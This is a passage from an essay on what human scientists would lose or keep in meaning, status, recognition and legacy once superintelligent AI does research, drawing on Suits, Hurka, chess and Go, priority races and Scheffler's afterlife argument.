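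A biologist who spent her days carrying out experiments designed by a machine would have both kinds of gap, and the loss of autonomy might well be the worse one. It is also easier to avoid, because she could leave if nobody needed her labour. She would then have more control over her time than any scientist before her, and would have to find something difficult to do with it.

Danaher and Nyholm also say a person can't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. The biologist seems to be doing this if she refuses to look at an answer that is already available. But a golfer also makes it harder than necessary to get a ball into a hole, and people admire good golfers.

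### The Grasshopper's utopia

Suits built a theory on the golfer's behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as his example of a concept that nobody could define, because games share only loose resemblances, but Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, defined it as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

His longer definition has four parts. The player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The player uses permitted means, such as hitting the ball with a club. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. Someone who leaves her boat at home and races round a lake on foot is playing a game, unlike someone who walks round it because she has no boat.

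The book is a comic dialogue based on Aesop's fable, in which the grasshopper sings all summer while the ants store food, and goes hungry in winter. Here the Grasshopper is the hero. He tells his followers that playing games is the ideal of existence, and he would rather die than work. *Grasshopper Theology*, a Christian reading of the book, describes how he dies before he can explain why, leaving two ants, Skepticus and Prudence, to work it out. Later he comes back to life and describes a utopia in which machines supply every material good on request and people have no other problems left to solve.

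Two of its inhabitants become restless. John Striver is tired of having everything and decides to build a house with his own hands, although he could have one instantly. William Seeker wants to do science and chooses to look for answers by experiment, although he could retrieve the answer to any scientific question from the computers.

*According to the Map, We've Only Gone Four Inches* quotes a passage about such characters from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's introduction to a later edition. Hurka writes that they play games just as golfers do, because they willingly use means they know to be less efficient. Seeker satisfies the whole definition. His goal is to know something, the rule he follows forbids him to ask the computer, and he accepts that rule only because he couldn't do research without it. The Grasshopper concludes that games must be the supreme good, since they are what people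 would still choose if they needed nothing.

Skepticus protests that most people won't want to spend their lives playing games. They want to believe that they are doing something useful, whether that is supporting a family or coming up with the theory of relativity. The Grasshopper doesn't have a good answer, and admits a troubling vision of how his utopia might end. The Strivers and Seekers decide that their lives are hardly worth living if those lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the machines' houses, and that scientists need to solve old problems again. They convince other people, turn them against the computers, and finally outlaw the computers. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. If someone could convince them that they had been playing games all along, they would feel that their lives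 had amounted to nothing.

The vision is uncomfortably close to some of the proposals for keeping problems back from machines. Setting aside open problems for people is harmless as long as they know the problems have been set aside, but the people in the vision have forgotten. They have purpose and are probably untroubled, but only because of a false belief that deprives them of everything the computers could have done.

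Still, the Grasshopper and Skepticus are partly talking about different things. The Grasshopper is talking about what would be worth doing in utopia, and Skepticus about what people could bring themselves to care about. Both could be right, which would be a problem on Wolf's view, since a meaningful life needs both a worthwhile activity and the person's attraction to it.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that a culture in which nothing was necessary would differ so much from any existing one that people today can't know what its games would be like, and so have no good reason to accept that playing them is the ideal way to live. He thinks the idea is more useful as a standard to aim at in designing games now. He may be right about the utopia as a whole, but Seeker's situation is no longer hard to imagine. Hundreds of mathematicians could have put themselves in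 it in October 2026 by not reading the manuscripts, though none of those who wrote about the episode seems to have found much consolation in that.

### Games as good in themselves

Hurka gave the best-known defence of games in his essay *Games and the Good* (2006). He argues only that games are good for their own sake, not that they are the supreme good. One reason is that doing difficult things is good, and games are difficult by design. Hurka compares the value of carrying out a chess plan, which fits many smaller aims together, with the value of knowledge that fits many facts together under an explanation. His other reason is that people who play a game for its own sake want it to be difficult, so they love something good, and it is good to love what is good.

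On this view, a game shows that a process can be worth more than what it produces. Getting the ball into the hole is worth a great deal, even though the ball in the hole is worth nothing. *Grasshopper Theology* argues instead that games matter only because the people who play them say they do. If Hurka is right, Seeker's research has value even when he doubts it, but on the other view it would lose its value as soon as he stopped believing in it.

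C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, explains how a person can care about winning something that doesn't matter. *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) distinguishes *achievement play*, in which a person plays because she wants to win, from *striving play*, in which she adopts the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. In Twister, the party game in which players tangle their limbs on a coloured mat, the fun is in falling over, but only if everybody is really trying not to fall. A striving player may refuse to read a strategy guide because it would spoil the struggle. When the game ends, she can drop the aim of winning without regret.

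Tsimerman, who just wanted to win, was an achievement player. Chu seems like a striving player, since she wanted the years of thinking more than the answer. But a striving player should be able to take up the aim again, and Chu doesn't seem to have been able to once the problem was solved. Perhaps she was never playing in Nguyen's sense. People can adopt a game's aim for an evening because they know it doesn't matter outside the game. Chu's problem had mattered to her and her colleagues for its own sake, and people can't easily choose to keep caring about something in that way.

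Danaher goes furthest in recommending games. As Scripter summarises his argument, AI could "sever" people from intellectual and moral goods, because machines would make the discoveries and solve the moral problems. Beauty and play would remain, so Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) proposes a society oriented around games, many of them in virtual worlds. He thinks games would still leave room for skill and achievement.

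Scripter (2022), in *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Danaher gives up too much. Some activities, probably including learning, change the person who does them, and a machine can't do those for her. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* raises a different objection. It defines achievement as using one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end, and argues that people who build a utopia on games wrongly take achievement, rather than play, to be the main value of games. By that definition, Seeker might have a good time but achieve little.

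The strongest opposition comes from *All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Ethics about work that is valuable in itself, such as scientific and philosophical research and the creation of art. The paper argues that AI would give people less reason to do this work, which could lead to "a great deskilling of humanity". Even if people carried on, the mere existence of machines that could do the work more efficiently would undermine its meaning and value. The paper therefore rejects both Danaher's utopia and the Grasshopper's, and concludes that the threat is a reason to slow AI down, though other reasons could outweigh it. In the biologist's case they probably would, because patients would die during the delay.

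### A cable car, a homework problem and an exam

Whether a machine's mere existence spoils an activity seems to depend on the activity. Since the 1950s, a cable car has run nearly to the top of the Aiguille du Midi, a 3,842-metre peak in the French Alps. Climbers ride up in it, walk down a snow ridge, and climb the south face back to the station. Few people would say the cable car makes their climb pointless, because the climbers want more than to be at the top.

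But if a tourist at the summit had a heart attack, it would be monstrous for the nearest doctor to insist on coming by the south face, although the climb would be as difficult as ever. While the families are waiting for a treatment, the biologist is in the doctor's position and has to take the cable car. Once they have it, she can climb, and Hurka's reasons would apply to her.

Proving a known theorem without looking at the proof resembles research more closely. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He solved them, apologised for taking so long, and learned some weeks later that they had been famous unsolved problems. He was in Seeker's state of mind, because he wrongly believed that other people knew the answers, and he still solved the problems.

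Dantzig's story supports Bradford, because the problems were just as hard whether or not somebody else had solved them. But it also counts against her account, or at least shows a gap in it. People have repeated the story for more than 80 years because the problems he took for homework were open. Danaher and Nyholm can explain this, since they count the value of the output as well as the effort. Someone who re-proves a theorem after a machine also has a small advantage that Dantzig only imagined he had, because they know the theorem is true and can't waste ten years trying to prove something false.

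A puzzle whose setter knows the answer is the purest case of a game. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians called First Proof set such puzzles for AI systems. It posted ten research questions that its members had already solved but not published, and released their solutions eight days later. Tamara Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, describes the result in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. The two systems the group tested solved two of the ten, including hers. Both systems used a technique that was not in her solution. It came from published work that neither system cited, and Kolda had to find the source herself.

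So a setter who knows the answer can still learn something from a solver. But a human solver could hardly hope to teach a superintelligent setter anything. The setter would know every route to the answer, including the one she was about to find, and could tell her how long she would probably take. It could also choose her a problem of exactly the right difficulty, an advantage that scientists studying nature have never had. Seeker might have better puzzles than any researcher before him but no chance of surprising anybody with a solution.

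### Chess and Go after the machines

Machines have been better than people at chess for a generation. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years the best players could no longer expect to win a match against a program on an ordinary computer. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, announced 100 million members at the end of 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Those totals include abandoned accounts, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix series about a chess prodigy. The figures show that a game can grow while machines are unbeatable at it, though not that the machines were good for chess.

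People also watch chess games between humans far more than games between programs, although the programs play better. Broadcasts usually carry a bar that shows, move by move, which side is winning, according to a program. A child watching at home can see that the world champion has made a mistake before the champion knows it. Viewers seem to enjoy the suspense of waiting to see whether a player will find the best move. In 2025 chess joined the Esports World Cup, a video-game festival in Saudi Arabia, where Magnus Carlsen won the chess title.

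The outcome was less cheerful for Go's most famous player, Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. Danaher and Nyholm write that he explained his retirement to reporters by saying that even if he became the number one, he would not be at the top. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world, and that he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art, and he thought people had lost much of their awe at creativity and originality since the machines came.

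Lee's statements are the best evidence that a machine's existence can spoil even a game for someone who plays it superbly. Other professionals reacted differently. Shin Jinseo, a South Korean who was 15 when Lee lost, became the strongest player in the world, and studied the programs so closely that fans gave him a nickname combining his name with the Korean for artificial intelligence. He had no long career before AlphaGo to compare with what followed. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that people's histories shape what they can find meaningful, so a new source of meaning may not make up for losing an old one, even if the new one is better. That fits the different reactions of Lee and Shin. It would also explain why Valette saw ruins after 46 years, and why a mathematician who starts in 2030 may not.

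Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They used a strong program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

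Lee complained that originality was disappearing, but this study found more of it. Both may be right, because the study counts a move as new if it is missing from the earlier record of human games, even if the player copied it from a program. Lee was talking about where ideas come from, and when a professional plays a brilliant move today, there is a suspicion that he learned it from a machine.

Go has not shared in the chess boom everywhere. Myongji University in South Korea decided to close its department of Go studies, partly because fewer people were taking up the game, though that decline may have little to do with AlphaGo. Yet people still care a great deal about who wins. In January 2025 the final of the LG Cup, a major international tournament, ended early in an angry dispute after the referee penalised the Chinese player Ke Jie for putting captured stones in the wrong place, and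 the Chinese Go Association refused to accept the result. In 2026, ten years after Lee's defeat, both games still have professional players, sponsors and international titles.

### Where science differs

The optimistic reply to Hampshire, that computers had not killed chess, is therefore true. But a sport never depended on people needing what it produced. Nobody needed checkmates for anything, so players lost no role in supplying others when machines could produce them more easily. Scientists have always supplied other people with discoveries. Biologists' discoveries were supposed to save lives, and pure mathematicians' theorems were at least supposed to tell other mathematicians something they didn't know.

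People can also keep playing a game after a machine has solved it, which isn't true of working on a scientific question. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts, or checkers, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Two people can still play without knowing the result in advance, because each of them will make mistakes. But once a machine has explained why the nerve cells die, the biologist can no longer be the one to discover it.

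Some activities have lost their practical use and become sports. People once sailed to carry cargo, rode horses to travel and hunted to eat. Engines and farms now do those jobs better, but people still sail, ride and hunt for pleasure, often with great skill and at considerable expense. Science could also become a sport, with rules against looking up answers and perhaps prizes for the most elegant rediscovery.

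But most of the cargo ships' crews did not become yachtsmen. The people who sail now are largely people who like sailing, while many of the old sailors had liked bringing in the cargo, or being paid for it. A scientist who loved the experiments could become a Seeker without much trouble, but one who loved being useful would have to learn to love something else. Skepticus may be right that most people are like the second scientist.

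Unlike Seeker, chess players also have opponents of their own strength, rules against computer help, ratings that record how well they are doing, and an audience that cares whether they find the move. Seeker has only his own promise not to look, and nobody checks whether he keeps it.

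## Status and recognition

Seeker has no audience, but scientists do, and they work partly for its good opinion. *Status* is a person's standing in other people's esteem. It is always relative, so the biologist can rise in a ranking only by passing somebody. *Recognition* is credit for what a person has done, and it doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Colleagues can rightly credit one team with finding a gene and another with finding out what it does. *Self-respect* is a person's sense that she meets the standards she cares about, and it may not need an audience.

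A scientist's status often doesn't match the recognition he deserves. A scientist who invents his data may have high status, though he deserves no recognition for the supposed discovery. Gregor Mendel deserved recognition for his experiments on peas from 1866, when he published them, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, 16 years after his death.

### How science pays

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists quarrel so often over who found something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He answered that scientists own almost nothing but the credit for their discoveries, because a discovery counts only once its finder has published it, and after that anyone may use it. *The reward system of science* (2017) lists the norms that Merton thought this system rewards: "communism" (the sharing of findings), universalism, disinterestedness and organised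 scepticism.

Another sociologist, Warren Hagstrom, compared a scientific paper to a gift. Journals don't usually pay their authors. A scientist gives her results to her colleagues, who give her esteem in return, and a citation is one way of acknowledging the gift. Egbert (2018), in *The Gift and Open Science*, traces the comparison to an essay on gift-giving that Marcel Mauss wrote nearly a century earlier. He argues that the comparison explains scientists' competition, rituals and punishments as well as their citations.

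But a gift is worth less to someone who can get the same thing for nothing. If the biologist's colleagues can ask a machine why the nerve cells die, they may be touched that she took the trouble to tell them, but they don't owe her much.

### What coming second costs

Scientists often talk as if the first to publish gets all the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams working on the same protein are after the same answer. Journals require scientists to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each deposit hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same molecule while both results are hidden, each finished the work without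 seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein counted the team whose result came out first as the winner and the other as scooped.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The winners were hard to predict, since obscure teams sometimes beat famous ones. The researchers adjusted for observable differences between teams.

Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, so they still got about 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

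Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected.

| | What the scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists may have been misinformed. Or coming second may hurt in a way that citations don't measure, and their guesses about citations may partly reflect that hurt.

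A biologist beaten by a machine would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the scooped teams had already finished their work and many had submitted a paper. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted papers submitted after a rival had published. Teams that lost the race earlier, after their first experiments but before depositing a result, took 1.4 years longer than the others and used the time to add structures and say more about what the protein does. The biologist could do the same only if there were something left to add to the machine's work.

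Scientists might also be relieved to lose the race to machines, since they would no longer need to rush. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition makes scientists rush and lowers the quality of their work. They could judge quality because the archive records how sharp each team's X-ray data are and how well its model fits them (Kellogg Insight, 2025).

### Whether the ranking survives

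Status may survive superintelligence because it ranks people against each other, and a machine that beats them all leaves them in the same order. Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, and computers now beat chess champions, but the fastest sprinter and the best chess players are still famous.

A story in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes this less certain. A man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while nobody else there can sink more than one. He and his neighbours think he is very good until Jerry West, a great professional, turns up. The man is still the best in the village, but that no longer means what it did. A superintelligence might affect scientists as West affected him if people see it as a rival, and as a car affects sprinters if they don't. Lee Sedol seems to have seen AlphaGo as a rival.

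Status also depends on people continuing to admire the ability. Before electronic calculators, people who could do enormous sums in their heads could make a living from it, and some became famous. Mental calculation still has a world championship that clearly ranks its competitors, but few people could name the winner. By contrast, people still admire climbers. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest. She calls that a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". In the same article, the mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone could justify paying for a university department if AI advances knowledge faster and more cheaply.

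Both of them could be right, since many mountaineers are admired and few are paid. But the merits of a proof, unlike the height of a mountain, are visible to hardly anyone. The public has mostly admired mathematicians on trust, believing that their work was difficult and important, so mathematicians may lose that admiration more easily. Colleagues who can follow the proof might still admire it.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes giving a paper no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to the indispensable human part, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. That leaves plenty to compare with the tools of 2026, but after superintelligence it would leave little except responsibility,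 so everyone would score close to zero and the ranking would end. The rule makes sense as a measure of what people add, but people rank sprinters without subtracting what a car could do. Scientists would keep their status only if people esteemed them for what they can do, whether or not anyone needs it done.

### Proving that the work is one's own

Scientists usually work out of sight and show people the result, unlike sprinters, who run in front of a crowd. People would therefore have to know which results came from a machine to rank scientists by ability.

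Examinations solve this by supervision. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad work for four and a half hours at a time without computers. Research takes years, and anyone who watched the biologist closely enough to certify her work would be treating her much as the warehouse managers treat the worker with the scanner. Examiners could question her about her discovery, but good answers would show only that she understood it, which she could have learned to do from a machine. They could ask for dated notebooks full of false starts, but a machine could write those too. The companies that run the machines could perhaps confirm that nobody in her laboratory had asked a machine the question, if people trusted the companies and every machine kept records.

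Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* reports that the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo presented his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, without AI and after nearly twelve years of work. Whether or not the proof is right, he started long before any machine could have helped, so he has an excuse for working without AI that a mathematician starting in 2030 won't have.

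Scientists could go back to competing in public. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty mathematical problems, and Tartaglia won by solving all of Fior's. Reputations and teaching posts could depend on these contests, so mathematicians had a reason to keep their best methods secret, and Tartaglia was furious when Girolamo Cardano published his. The system Merton described rewarded people for publishing instead. Secrecy would do much less harm if the methods were already available from machines, but the winners would be admired as performers rather than as discoverers.

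### Who gets the attention

According to a column in Mint, Tao thinks mathematics could move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. Colleagues might then fail to admire a good human proof because it would be hard to find among the machines' proofs.

Reputation also draws attention. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one in the races Hill and Stein studied, it received 65% of the pair's citations. When the obscure laboratory won, it received 46%, less than the team it had beaten. If readers came to regard an AI company as the most reliable source, a person could occasionally make a discovery first and still be overlooked.

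So far, some of the recognition has gone to the people who build or direct the machines. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributed the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". On the same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited mathematicians at OpenAI who directed 10,000 AI agents. In structural biology, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Few people can gain status this way, and no one could if machines started designing their own successors.

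### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories ask the same machine the biologist's question and get the same answer on the same night. Laboratory A publishes the answer and says that a machine found the mechanism. Laboratory B publishes it as the work of its own scientists. A third, Laboratory C, finds the mechanism by itself after five years.

Suppose readers would give 100 points of esteem to work they knew was unaided and 20 to work they knew a machine had done. Scientist A admits using a machine, B used one but claims to have worked unaided, and C truthfully claims to have worked unaided. Readers can't tell B from C. If 80% of the papers that claim to be unaided are telling the truth, a sensible reader gives each of them 84 points (80% of 100 plus 20% of 20). A gets 20 points and B gets 84. C also gets 84, which is 16 fewer than if nobody lied.

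A's staff will notice this. As more laboratories copy B, the claim to have worked without the machine is worth less. It is worth 60 points if half the claims are true and 36 if one in five is. It never falls below the 20 points that A gets for honesty, so laboratories still gain by hiding the machine, and C gets less and less credit for its five years of work. Honest sellers of used cars have the same trouble when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

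Fear of exposure could stop this. If B's claim is worth 84 points and B would drop to zero when caught, it does better by hiding the machine unless the chance of being caught is above 76%. If B would also lose 100 points that it had earned earlier, a 35% chance would be enough to deter it. Severe penalties can therefore make up for poor detection, but only partly, and they would also fall on anyone accused by mistake.

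Scientists in A get the recognition they deserve but have little status. Scientists in B have status they don't deserve, and they know it. Scientists in C deserve both recognition and status but can't prove that they do, though they can at least respect themselves.

Alpöge behaved like A and became famous. International Business Times reports that he openly said Claude often "outpaced" him. But crediting Claude was also good advertising for his employer, and a university biologist who wants a promotion has no such reason to be candid.

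### Credit rules in 2025 and 2026

After a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author, leading journals ruled in 2023 that a program can't be an author because it can't answer for the work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging consensus among publishers on this point. Many journals now ask authors to declare where and how they used AI, but Jimenez and colleagues say that disclosure is voluntary and impossible to police, and that nobody knows yet what effect it has on researchers. They suggest attaching to each manuscript a machine-readable record of what the AI did, along with code that lets others run the work again. Such a record would help Laboratory A describe its use of AI precisely, but Laboratory B would leave things out of it.

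Other changes have dealt with the flood of machine-written work. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv introduced penalties for submitting unchecked AI errors such as invented references, which punishes carelessness more than concealment. Jimenez and colleagues also mention Parallel arXiv, an experiment that would give AI-generated papers their own automated review process. Keeping machines' papers separate protects the attention that people's papers get, as long as authors submit their papers to the right place. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and limited each researcher to six applications a year.

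The Clay Institute has the hardest case and has not yet changed its rules. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the institute considers an award only after publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's case is more awkward, because the rules allow the institute to pay one person or several but do not cover work done with AI. Dagens PS points out that Claude cannot receive the money in any case.

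On Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a clause in the rules that lets the institute name in the citation people whose earlier insights were crucial, or recommend including them in the award. Since an AI can't receive the Navier–Stokes prize, the post imagined it going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had led to the success. This would be recognition in the strict sense, and similar rules could give people credit for other machine results. But they would get harder to apply as machines built more on one another's work and less on people's.

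Merton's bargain also depends on scientists being able to keep an idea to themselves until they publish it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the central question in that dispute was whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had begun its effort after learning of related work. A scientist who suspects this can happen has a reason to avoid the tools.

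Universities seem to have changed least, and most reforms are still only proposals. The Mint column suggests giving more credit and funding for teaching, explaining other people's results and building shared databases. Jimenez and colleagues want promotion to depend on depth, reproducibility and insight instead of the number of papers. Committees have counted papers partly because counting is easy, and neither proposal explains how to measure the alternatives.

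### Not enough room at the top

Even if all these difficulties had solutions, status could not satisfy everybody. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called some things *positional goods* because their value to one person depends on how few others have them. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better. Machines could make food, houses and cures abundant, but they couldn't give everyone a high rank. People could therefore still compete for status when everything else was plentiful, but status can't give all of them a purpose, because half of all biologists will be in the bottom half however hard they work.

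The usual reply is that there can be many rankings. If 10,000 biologists share one ranking, one in a thousand can be in the top ten, but if they divide into 100 specialities of 100 people, one in ten can be in the top ten of their speciality. Nozick thought the best way to avoid wide differences in self-esteem was for people to value many different things and not agree on which mattered most. Friedman's *Gift Economy x 2* describes someone who gives his work away to people who share his interest. They know his name and treat him as important, which rewards him in addition to his enjoyment and the sense of a useful job done. People without jobs would have more time for communities like this, and a group of a hundred can read one another's work without public attention.

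People also rank status hierarchies against each other, and the best of twelve experts on one kind of beetle knows that the field is small. Splitting a hierarchy into smaller ones also doesn't help the nine in ten people below the top tenth of each, unless they rank higher in another hierarchy and care more about that one. Recognition is easier to share, because all twelve beetle experts can rightly be credited with something if each has done work the others value.

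### Esteem as a sign

Status might still be a poor thing to live for, even for those who win it. Jimenez and colleagues insist that scientists are not entertainers and do science to understand nature. They worry about science becoming a marketplace of individual careers. Wolf thinks a meaningful life needs an object worthy of love, and it is hard to see how one's own reputation could be one. A scientist who would be just as happy to be famous for a false result seems to be missing the point of her work.

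Most scientists probably would not be just as happy with praise they hadn't earned. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of being worthy of praise, and thought that people get little solid satisfaction from praise they know they haven't earned. On this view, a biologist values esteem mainly as evidence that her work is good. She cares about doing good work and can't easily judge alone whether she has, so wanting that evidence isn't vain.

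A superintelligent machine could tell a scientist exactly how good her work was, more accurately and kindly than any referee. If she still wanted her colleagues to admire it, she must have wanted something besides evidence of its quality, perhaps to matter to people she admires. That is a better motive than vanity, and a machine's verdict doesn't satisfy it. But to satisfy it she needs colleagues who still do science and can tell when someone has done it well.

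What admiration is evidence of also depends on the reason for it. If her colleagues admire the biologist for explaining the machine's answer so clearly that medical students finally understand it, she has evidence that she has done something worth doing. If they admire her for spending five years on what the machine did overnight, she has evidence that she is persistent and skilful, and she has to decide how much she values that.

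## Legacy

Many scientists hope that somebody will use their work, or at least remember it, after they die. A *legacy* is what a person leaves that later people use, remember or carry on. It differs from status, which depends on people alive now, and from contribution. Mendel had almost no standing among biologists when he died, and he may have made little difference to genetics. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published the ratios Mendel had found in peas, and both said they had worked them out before reading his paper. If that is true, genetics would have begun at about the same time without him. Students still learn Mendel's laws, though few have heard of Correns.

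A scientist can leave four things of this kind:

- *A named result*: a law, theorem or method that later people know as hers.
- *Students*: people who work in the way she taught them, and who sometimes form a school.
- *A place in a tradition*: a part in an inquiry that began before her and goes on after her, whether or not anyone remembers which part was hers.
- *A record*: something that shows a later reader that she lived and what she thought about.

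### Names and records

Mendel's case shows that a result can be named after someone even if others would have found it anyway. But Mendel published 34 years before the others, and biologists wanted to name the laws after somebody. Once machines do the research, a person may no longer be first, and scientists may no longer want to name results after anybody. Gowers (2026), in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, doubts that theorems will go on having owners. He suggests that people might get used to this, since astronomers don't name stars after themselves and most stars have no name.

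Names also disappear when a result succeeds. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians cite the work a proof relies on directly, but not the work behind that. They therefore stop citing an author as others build on her result. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and it is why nobody cites Newton when they use calculus. If machines add ten layers of theorems in a year, this could happen to a mathematician before she finishes her next paper.

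Suppose a mathematician publishes a proof on Monday after four years of work, and on Friday a machine produces a shorter proof of a more general theorem, so hers is never taught. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Bumiller reports that Tao fears young mathematicians may lose years of work in the present rush. Scientists have long expected to be overtaken. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber told students that their work would be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years, and that they should want this. But he expected later scientists to overtake them by building on their work. If the machine used an idea from the mathematician's proof, she has this usual kind of legacy, only sooner. If it didn't use her paper, she leaves a record that she proved the theorem herself.

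A record can be very valuable even when nobody needs the result. In the tenth century a scribe, probably in Constantinople, copied several works by Archimedes onto parchment. Somebody later scraped off the ink and reused the parchment for a prayer book. In 1906 the Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg read the faint traces and found the only known copy of the *Method*, in which Archimedes explains how he discovered theorems by imagining shapes on a balance. Archimedes wrote that he expected his contemporaries or successors to use the method to find theorems that had not occurred to him.

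Almost nobody had the chance to use Archimedes' *Method* to find theorems. By the time it was rediscovered in 1906, mathematicians had been using calculus for more than two centuries and no longer needed it. They treasured it anyway, because it showed how Archimedes thought. A superintelligent machine could invent better methods in a moment, but it could not recover what Archimedes wrote if no copy had survived. People can read the *Method* today because a scribe, whose name is unknown and who discovered nothing himself, copied it.

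The biologist could also leave a record by keeping her notebooks, even though a machine had found the mechanism first. But Heiberg wanted to read Archimedes because of who Archimedes was. If millions of people leave notebooks, most of the notebooks will go unread, except perhaps by a grandchild.

### The asteroid and the last generation

A place in a tradition also depends on later people, and perhaps on what they choose to do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has the best-known argument about how much people rely on those who come after them. In his Berkeley lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which he later turned into the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

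Scheffler asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, and that scientists looking for a cure for cancer might well lose heart, because the cure may take generations to find and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. Yet cancer researchers already know that they may die before their work succeeds, and they carry on cheerfully. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the survival of strangers matters more to people than their own.

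Someone might object that the horror of the asteroid is really about family and friends. So Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. James describes a spreading boredom and despair, and Scheffler finds this believable. He suspects that people might even find less reward in reading novels or trying to understand quantum mechanics. His argument has three steps:

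1. If people knew that nobody would come after them, they would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.
2. They would not think a drug that made them falsely expect later generations was as good as really having them. So they believe that the value of those activities depends on there actually being later people.
3. For at least some activities, they are right.

The first step is a conjecture about psychology, illustrated mainly by a novel, and Scheffler admits that nobody can check it. He is confident that the third step holds for cures and for efforts to keep a community going, but less sure about intellectual work. If a historian in the infertile world gave up his research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making a mistake, or he might have learned that the research's value had always depended on a human future.

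*Death and the Afterlife* mostly describes how people would react. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) asks how they ought to react. It argues that there could be enough other meaningful projects to make up for the loss, although lamenting it would still be fitting. That seems a sensible attitude to a lost legacy too. Duminil-Copin can be right to grieve even if his life goes on to be just as good.

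If superintelligence is safe, humanity still has a future, so the first step doesn't apply directly. But the biologist relied on later people in several ways, and machines affect each of these differently.

| What she relied on | If nobody comes after her | If people do, and machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finishing the search for a cure | Nobody finishes it | Machines finish it, probably without using her work |
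| Many people benefiting for a long time | Hardly anyone benefits | They benefit sooner |
| Readers | There are soon none | They may prefer to ask a machine |
| Successors in her field | There are none | There are some if people still want to learn it |

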